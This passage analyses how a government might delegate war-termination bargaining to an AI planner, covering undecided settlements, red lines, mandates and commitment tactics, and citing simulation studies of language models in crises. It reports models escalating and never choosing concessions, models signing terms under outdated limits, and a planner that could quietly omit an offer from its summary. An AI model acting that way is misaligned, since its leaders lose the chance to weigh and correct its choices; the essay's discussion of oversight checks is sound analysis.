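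Being undecided also differs from finding two options equally good. If A's leaders thought X exactly as good as fighting on, another 2% of the province would make them accept. Here the extra 2% raises X's scores only to 56 and 47.3, and the ministers still disagree. The staff can use small improvements like this as a test. If a leader hesitates over both X and a slightly better X, the staff shouldn't record X as the floor.

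### Objectives that leaders leave out

Even a large set of formulas fails if all of them omit something that matters. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, then showed them a longer list and asked which other objectives were relevant. In three studies, people had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and they rated the missing ones about as important as those they had listed. The researchers found the same pattern at a technology company.

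A long list may give people new objectives as well as remind them of ones they already had, so some of those later choices may not reflect objectives they held beforehand. The result still matters for a planner, because leaders may leave out something important. Suppose A's leaders list the province, the guarantee and the prisoners but forget the reservoir that supplies their capital. Every formula in the set then gives the reservoir a weight of zero. If B offers 60% of the province and a full guarantee in exchange for the reservoir, the planner will accept, because every formula rates the offer as acceptable.

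As with the added clause on fishing rights, the planner should treat such an offer as undecided. Better questions would also help. In a 2010 follow-up, Bond, Carlson and Keeney found that people listed more objectives when they saw the names of broad categories, or when someone warned them that they had missed important objectives and challenged them to do better.

### Why leaders stay vague

Forcing ministers to agree on a precise bottom line can break up a government. After the War Cabinet's argument on 27 May 1940, Halifax, the foreign secretary, told a colleague that he could no longer work with Churchill. Churchill took him for a walk in the garden and calmed him without conceding the point. If ministers had been forced to vote on ceding Malta that afternoon, Halifax might have resigned from a coalition that was 17 days old.

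Vagueness also gives leaders time to learn more. On 26 May nobody in London knew how much of the army would escape from Dunkirk. By 4 June ships had rescued 338,226 Allied soldiers, so a bottom line fixed on 26 May would by then have relied on an outdated forecast.

Vague wording can make a settlement possible by letting each side describe it as a success. Diplomats call this *constructive ambiguity*. The Allied reply to Japan in August 1945 put the emperor under the authority of the occupation commander but did not say whether the throne would survive. Japan's military chiefs spent a night pressing Foreign Minister Shigenori Tōgō to ask for a more exact answer. He refused because he expected the Allies to take the question as a rejection. The emperor found the reply acceptable, and the war ended.

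The objection is that a planner has to fill any gap with a guess, because tomorrow's orders will either send troops forward or hold them back. A general has to guess too, but usually knows the ministers and can sense when they are avoiding a subject. An AI planner's guess may come from its training or the wording of its prompt, so an engineer who has never met the ministers could in effect settle their argument.

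Leaders can keep much of the benefit of vagueness if they mark some settlements as undecided and tell the planner how to handle them. The War Cabinet would have needed to agree only on what a planner should do if somebody offered peace in exchange for Malta, not on whether the trade was worth making. But writing down which settlements are undecided creates a list that can leak.

### Four instructions for undecided settlements

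Suppose B offers X and gives A two days to reply. A's foreign minister scores X at 55 and its defence minister scores it at 46, so the planner can't decide from their weights. A's leaders could have told the planner in advance to ask them, keep the option open, assume the worst, or use a default.

Asking takes time. Suppose either minister is equally likely to win the argument. Accepting at once is worth 50.5 on average, and fighting on is worth 50. If the planner asks first, A gets 55 when the foreign minister wins and 50 when the defence minister does, or 52.5 on average. If each day of delay reduces the value to A of an accepted peace by half a point, asking is better than accepting at once as long as the answer comes within eight days. But B's offer lapses after two days, and if the ministers are still arguing then, A is left with 50.

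In August 1945 Japan's leaders took more than two days to agree on a response to the Allied reply. President Harry Truman had suspended the bombing, but he resumed it after the Allies took the delay and Tokyo's coded messages as signs of refusal. More than 400 bombers attacked Japan on 14 August and more than 300 that night. Asking leaders for their terms also works only if they answer. Churchill dismissed questions about hypothetical terms, and Chamberlain thought only concrete proposals would bring clarity, but these tend to arrive when time is short.

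A planner told to keep the option open avoids any step that would settle the matter. It might request a longer deadline, suggest a brief ceasefire, or postpone an offensive that would make B withdraw the offer. Delay can help the enemy militarily. On 24 May 1940 Hitler halted his tanks outside Dunkirk, apparently to consolidate his forces rather than to leave room for peace, and the 48-hour halt helped the British army escape. Asking for a pause may also weaken a side's will to fight. Churchill feared that once Britain began discussing terms, its people would lose their resolve and it could not return to fighting as before.

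A planner that assumes the worst judges every offer by the least favourable formula in the set, so it refuses X. This is quick and protects A from a peace that one of its ministers would consider worse than war. But the planner also refuses W, Y and Z, so A keeps fighting although each minister would accept two of the four. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar rule in 1986, under which people keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better by every standard they hold. During a war the status quo is fighting. If A and B had already stopped fighting on the terms of X, Bewley's rule would tell the planner to keep the peace, because the foreign minister prefers X to war. The planner's advice would then depend on whether A was already at war, although neither minister's values had changed.

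With a default, leaders decide in advance what happens if nobody answers in time. They might give the foreign minister the final word, or tell the planner to accept any offer that the average weights put above 50. A default works however short the deadline is, but it will sometimes be wrong, and choosing one may restart the quarrel the leaders had been avoiding. An enemy can also exploit it. If B learned that the planner accepts borderline offers when A's ministers don't reply, it could send such an offer at three in the morning with a deadline of six.

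The best choice depends on why the bottom line is missing. Asking suits leaders who haven't decided, because a concrete offer may help them make up their minds. It helps less when leaders have already heard each other's arguments and still disagree. They need a default that specifies who decides, as Japan's council needed the emperor to decide. Leaders who are vague on purpose will usually want the planner to keep the option open as long as it can.

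A government that doesn't know which condition it will be in could combine the instructions. On receiving X, the planner would contact both ministers at once. While it waited, it could propose a ceasefire but not launch a new offensive. If the ministers still disagreed after 36 hours, the president would decide alone. If nobody could reach the president either, the planner would tell B that A had not yet decided. That would reveal some hesitation, but B would have less reason than the Allies had in 1945 to mistake a delay for a refusal.

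## From an acceptable set to an agreement

Even if A's ministers agree on an answer, B must also sign the settlement, and B has its own scoring formula. Suppose B gives 60 points to keeping the province, 30 to keeping out A's foreign guarantor and 10 to holding the prisoners, and that it values fighting on at 47.

| Settlement | A's score (floor 50) | B's score (floor 47) | Who would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
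| W: 60% of the province, prisoners | 45 | 54 | Only B |
| X: 40%, full guarantee | 55 | 46 | Only A |
| Y: 80% | 40 | 52 | Only B |
| Z: 20%, full guarantee, prisoners | 60 | 48 | Both |

Of the four, only Z is in the zone of agreement. It is also better than X for both sides. In moving from X to Z, A gives up a fifth of the province, which is worth 10 points to A and 12 to B, and gets back prisoners who are worth 15 to A and 10 to B.

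### The three methods in one war

A planner with the leaders' true formula accepts X and Z, prefers Z, and proposes it. B signs, and A gets a peace worth 60.

Now suppose the leaders add a red line, that A must recover at least 40% of the province. *PieArena* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, describes one way to formalize this, by giving any forbidden outcome a value of minus infinity so that no gain elsewhere can make up for it. Z is then ruled out, B refuses X, and the war goes on. Considering settlements beyond the original four hardly helps. If the guarantee must be full or absent, the only settlements that respect the red line and satisfy both sides give A its prisoners and between 70% and 72% of the province, with no guarantee. For A, these settlements are less than one point better than war. If the leaders would refuse Z anyway, the planner has done its job. But if they picked 40%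 as a round number before anyone had described Z to them, they are continuing the war over a figure they don't believe in.

A planner whose preference model is learned from speeches that overweight territory, with weights of 65, 20 and 15, picks W or Y. B would accept either, so the talks would go quickly, but A's leaders would like the resulting peace less than war. With those weights, the planner's scores for the four settlements are exactly the same as B's, so it would negotiate for the outcomes B prefers.

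Finally, suppose the leaders ranked X, W and Y, accepted only X, and never saw Z. If B refuses X and offers Z, the planner has to ask the leaders whether Z is acceptable.

| Instruction | What the planner would accept | Result with B | Worth to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with the true weights | X, Z | Z | 60 |
| Same formula with a red line at 40% | X | War | 50 |
| Model learned from speeches | W, Y | W or Y | 45 or 40 |
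| Ranked list without Z | X, and asks about Z | Z if the leaders answer in time, otherwise war | 60 or 50 |

The formula does best here only because its weights are right. With the mistaken weights it would do as badly as the learned model, which could match the true formula if it were fitted to good answers. Using the list is slower, but A never ends up with a peace worse than war as long as the leaders' verdicts are current.

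The methods also work well together. The leaders had already rejected W and Y by name, so a planner with both the learned model and the list could have detected that the model's top-ranked settlement was one they had refused. A formula or a learned model is good at finding candidates such as Z among thousands of combinations, and checking it against a short list of real verdicts is a good way to catch its mistakes.

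### Who pays for each error

The red line made A's set too narrow, and the speeches made it too wide. When the set is too narrow, A gets 50 points instead of 60 and B gets 47 instead of 48. These points measure the losses as the two governments weigh them. The people who die are soldiers and civilians on both sides, and A's formula counts B's dead only as much as A's leaders care about them.

When the set is too wide, A loses 5 or 10 points compared with war and B gains 7 or 5, so B has no reason to point out the mistake. Much of the loss falls on the people who live in the land that A gives up or who relied on the missing guarantee, and some may fall on a later government that has to fight again.

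Leaders are also much more likely to notice a set that is too wide than one that is too narrow. Leaders who have to approve the final text will read W before they sign it, but they may never hear of Z if the planner turned it down on their behalf.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, found a similar contrast in an experiment where one language model played three representatives, each trying to do well for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the plan to put to a vote, and any of the three could veto it. Representatives rejected all 83 plans that would have left their own group with fewer points and approved all 37 that helped everyone.

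The proposer had trouble choosing a plan. Two of the four plans would have left every group better off, so a random choice would have succeeded half the time, but the proposer chose one of them in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed it how many groups would gain under each plan, it succeeded in 31 of 60, about as often as a random choice would. A right of veto protects A's leaders from W but doesn't help them get Z. To help them get Z, the planner would have to report the offers it turned down and the settlements it thinks both sides might accept.

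### Estimating the enemy's set

The planner has to estimate B's formula. Suppose it gets B's weights right but puts B's floor at 49 instead of 47. It then concludes that B would accept only W and Y, finds no overlap with A's set, and recommends fighting on. An error in the weights can have the same effect. If the planner estimates B's weights at 50, 40 and 10, because B's newspapers write about little except the foreign guarantor, it scores Z at 40 for B and never proposes it.

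B's floor also depends on B's beliefs about the war, which may be wrong, and on what its leaders expect to happen to them at home. A planner that estimates B's floor from its own forecast will predict that B will concede when B still thinks it is winning. The simplest way to find out whether B would accept Z is to offer it, but making the offer reveals to B that A would accept a fifth of the province.

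How much to demand depends on the same estimate. In the earlier example of a single final demand, A had to choose between a safe 0.70 and a 0.90 that B would concede only if its cost of war was high. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, give the general rule. A should make the larger demand when

q > (cL + cA) / (cH + cA)

where q is the probability that B's cost is high, cH and cL are B's possible high and low costs, and cA is A's own cost. With costs of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.15, the threshold is 0.25 / 0.45, or about 56%, so A was right to ask for 0.90 when it put the probability at two-thirds.

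Suppose the true probability is 50% but the planner estimates it at 60%. It demands 0.90 when it should have demanded 0.70. A's average result is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.675, only 0.025 less than the safe demand would have brought. The error barely lowers A's average result, but it turns a certain peace into an even chance of war. Leaders who care about that difference should set the cost of war in their instructions high enough to reflect it, or limit the risk of war the planner may take.

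If B quickly agrees to 0.90, A's planner also learns that B's cost of war is high, and might withdraw the offer and ask for more. Governments have long feared this. Pericles warned the Athenians that if they gave in to one demand, they would immediately face a greater one. Fey and colleagues find that, in their model, the proposer has no reason to ask for more, because 0.90 was already the most that a high-cost B would concede. Their result concerns private information about the cost of war, and a planner that learned something new about B's army might have a reason to raise its demand. A's leaders can prevent this by forbidding the planner to reopen terms that B has accepted.

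### Money and new issues

Two sides can sometimes avoid war even when the zone is empty, if one pays the other. Under the red line of 40%, X is the only one of the four settlements that A can accept. A scores it five points above its floor, and B scores it one point below its own. Suppose $100 million is worth one point to each side. If A pays B between $100 million and $500 million, X is better than war for both. W is also better than war for both if B pays A between $500 million and $700 million. No payment can make Y acceptable to both, because A would need ten points and B has only five to spare.

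Adding a new issue can have the same effect. If B wants fishing rights that are worth 3 points to B and 1 to A, adding them to X gives A 54 and B 49. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling gives an example of why this matters. Two neighbours would each give eight hours a week to have a scout troop, but running it takes one person ten hours, so neither will do it without something in return. They can agree if the one who doesn't run the troop pays the other or does five hours of gardening for them.

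A planner can make these trades only if its instructions put a value on money and fishing rights. Otherwise it has to treat X plus $300 million as an undecided settlement. Offering money can also backfire when the dispute is over something people hold sacred, as it did in the surveys of Israelis and Palestinians.

Another risk of a wider agenda is that B can use it to make threats as well as offer benefits. Schelling imagines a negotiation over tariffs on cheese and cars, in which one country threatens to raise an unrelated tariff out of spite. If the other country's negotiators are instructed to discuss only cheese and cars, they cannot bargain over the threat. A planner authorized to discuss everything would have to consider a threat by B to cut off a river. A's leaders could reduce this risk by listing the issues the planner may add on its own and having it pass any other proposal to them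 without comment.

### Authority to advise, propose or accept

Each extension of a planner's mandate saves time but removes a check. A planner with a mandate only to advise compares the offers, and A's leaders negotiate. With a mandate to propose, it can offer B a settlement, but A isn't bound until its leaders approve. With a mandate to accept, it can bind A without that approval.

A settlement needs nearly as much checking before the planner proposes it as before the planner accepts it. Suppose the planner trained on speeches offers W and B accepts. A's leaders can still refuse, but B will now treat 60% of the province without a guarantee as something A has already conceded, much as Assad treated Rabin's conditional offer. A's leaders will then have to bargain their way back from terms they never agreed to.

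A mandate to accept an offer, like the one Trist had for an approved draft, makes most sense when the offer may lapse before anyone can reach the leaders. The planner must also have the latest version of the mandate. Otherwise, it may sign terms that meet only an outdated limit, as some models did in SovereignNegotiation-Bench.

Ordinary software can make such a mandate safer. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a layer that checks agents' messages against a set of rules before the other side receives them. Their agents used separate message types for offers, counter-offers, acceptances and refusals. In 30 trials with each of two models, agents using this formal structure reached agreement every time, compared with about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation, a difference of one or two negotiations. A war planner would gain more from the structure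 itself, because if only a formal acceptance can bind A, a friendly sentence in a long exchange can't commit it to anything.

Leaders can choose different levels of authority for different parts of the set. They could let the planner accept terms that every minister scores far above fighting on, let it propose terms that every minister scores a little above fighting on, and have it report the rest.

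A mandate covers what an agent may propose or accept, but not what it may refuse. A planner that may only advise can still leave offer Z out of its morning summary because it thinks the offer is poor, and the war will continue just as if the planner had rejected Z. So the instruction should require the planner to pass on every offer B makes, along with any objections it has.

### Rigid instructions as bargaining power

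All of this assumes that A wants a planner that can make concessions. Schelling argued that a negotiator often does better by being unable to make them. He describes a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe a buyer who merely says that $16,000 is the limit. But if the buyer is an agent for a company whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months, and the seller knows this, then the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

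A's floor is 0.45 and B will concede up to 0.70. If A sends a planner that cannot accept less than 0.69, B has to choose between keeping 0.31 and fighting a war worth 0.30 to it. B should settle, and A gets 0.69 instead of the 0.575 it would get by splitting the difference.

The tactic works only if B sees the instruction, believes that A can't change it in time, and hasn't already bound itself to something else. The demand must also be within B's limit. If A has misjudged that limit and B will concede only 0.68, A's rigid planner is enough to cause a war.

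A would struggle to convince B that its AI planner is committed to a position, even though the planner never gets tired or embarrassed. A can show B the planner's instructions, but B can't easily check that the planner is running on them, and A's leaders could rewrite them in minutes. Schelling saw the same weakness in contracts. If a buyer has promised a third party to pay no more than $16,000, the seller can ask the third party to release the buyer. B would likewise ask A's president to release the planner from its commitment. To make the commitment believable, A would have to make its own leaders unable to intervene during a war.

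He also thought a commitment usually needs a principle behind it, because nobody believes a union will strike rather than accept a fraction less than $2.07½ an hour. A demand for the provincial capital would be more convincing than a demand for 0.69.

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies games in which both sides send agents and everyone knows the agents' contracts. It shows that every Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where neither side can gain without the other losing, can become the game's only equilibrium. In the dispute between A and B, every share from 0.45 to 0.70 is Pareto optimal and war is not, so visible instructions could guarantee peace. But the theorem gives A no particular reason to expect 0.69, because other contracts would lead just as surely to 0.46.

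It also depends on the contracts being visible, and governments usually hide their instructions. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use a simple game to show why visibility matters. The proposer can make a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder playing in person will accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer. But the responder could instead hire an agent who earns a fee only by refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. If the proposer can see that contract, the high offer is the only sensible choice.

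If the contract is hidden, the proposer might assume that the agent would take the $1. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that, by one standard test of equilibrium, the possible outcomes with hidden contracts are the same as without agents. Koçkesen and Ok reply that merely seeing an agent can be informative, because nobody would pay an agent to play exactly as they would have played themselves. That reasoning is weaker for an AI planner, because a government has plenty of other reasons to use one, such as speed, so B can't infer much about the planner's instructions from its existence.

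Laboratory evidence suggests the opposite. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that responders who used an agent with hidden instructions got a smaller share, because proposers expected the agent to be more willing to accept a tough offer. If B thinks AI systems are eager to please, A could suffer the same disadvantage.

### Two rigid agents

B can also use Schelling's tactic of committing to a tougher limit. Suppose A's planner can accept no less than 0.65 and B's can concede no more than 0.50. The true zone still runs from 0.45 to 0.70, but no share in it is acceptable to both planners. The result is a war worth 0.45 to A and 0.30 to B, when a share of 0.575 for A would have left each side 0.125 better off.

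Schelling pointed out that when commitments are absolute, the side that commits first wins, so both have reason to hurry. If the two bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives. AI planners would shorten the delay between messages, but they would also let both sides commit within seconds. If each government's attempt to bind its planner works 80% of the time, independently of the other's, both will succeed 64% of the time.

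Committing to 0.69 is a poor gamble for A. Compared with splitting the difference, A gains 0.115 if B gives way and loses 0.125 if there is a stalemate. A therefore needs slightly better than even odds that B will give way, assuming a war is no worse than its expected score.

Economists disagree about how often rival commitments end this way. Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, note that people who bargain face to face in the laboratory are extremely good at reaching deals, while real negotiations often break down. They attribute the difference to real negotiators being agents acting for someone else. But in the model of Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, each side tries to commit by attaching penalties to its own concessions, and bargainers who are familiar with each other still agree at once. The model also has equilibria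 with delay, and two states at war, each trying out a new kind of planner, are unlikely to have that familiarity.

Coalitions make agreement harder. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyses talks in which each party can declare that it will reject anything below its own threshold. Every equilibrium is efficient when a majority can decide, but there is always an inefficient one when everyone must agree. A peace treaty resembles the unanimity case because it needs the consent of everyone who could keep fighting.

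If B has committed itself, A can sometimes help it back down. Schelling recommends reinterpreting the commitment so that the opponent can concede without appearing to break its word. B might do the same for A's red line by offering Z plus joint administration of another fifth of the province, which A's leaders could describe as recovering 40%. A planner that applied the red line literally would count only 20% as recovered and refuse the offer. Seeing the offer's appeal takes a politician's judgment, which is another reason for A to let its leaders change the planner's instructions, even though this gives up some bargaining power.

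### Whether AI agents use the lower part of their set

A planner can identify the acceptable settlements correctly and still avoid those that look like defeat. For example, Z is worth 10 points more to A than war, but it leaves four-fifths of the province with the enemy.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Eight of these were concessions, such as withdrawing from forward outposts, or stopping military activity and proposing a ceasefire. No model chose any of the eight in 329 turns. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 of their choices (6.9%). After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent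 chose a less aggressive action only 25% of the time.

Payne suggests that the models may have learned from training how to escalate but not how to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design is a simpler explanation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory. In one scenario the prompt included a warning that appearing weak would cause "a cascade of defections" among allies, and in another that defeat would mean the end of the government. A game could end in total victory, surrender, mutual destruction or at the turn limit, but never in a settlement that both sides had agreed to. Because conceding gained a side nothing and the models had no instruction about which terms were good enough, the result is weak evidence that they would have refused Z.

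*Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for language models, does allow agreed peace, but the models accepted only one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. Again, the scoring explains much of this. A win is worth 3 points and a peace 1 point. If a loss is worth nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever its chance of winning is above one-third. Unless the game can end without a winner, at least one of the two players always has a chance of one-half or more, so the zone of agreement is empty when both judge the odds correctly. Ceasefires were unattractive because they stopped tanks but not the building of nuclear weapons.

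Models behave very differently in ordinary bargaining. Ali's representatives approved every plan that left all the groups better off. Albayaydh and Zhao cite earlier findings that models often accept an offer when a better one is available, and suspect this is partly because models are trained to be agreeable.

Time pressure matters too. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. They were also deadlines for winning, whereas B's two-day limit on an offer is a deadline for agreeing.

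So the same kind of model may concede too little in a story about a nuclear crisis and too much in an everyday negotiation. A government could test its own planner by keeping the scores fixed and changing the words. It would write a set of offers worth between 51 and 60 to A, then describe each one both as an exchange of land for security and as a withdrawal under fire, with and without a deadline. A planner that follows its instructions should accept them all. If it accepts Z as an exchange but refuses it as a withdrawal, the effect in a real war would be the same as a red line at 40% that no leader had drawn.
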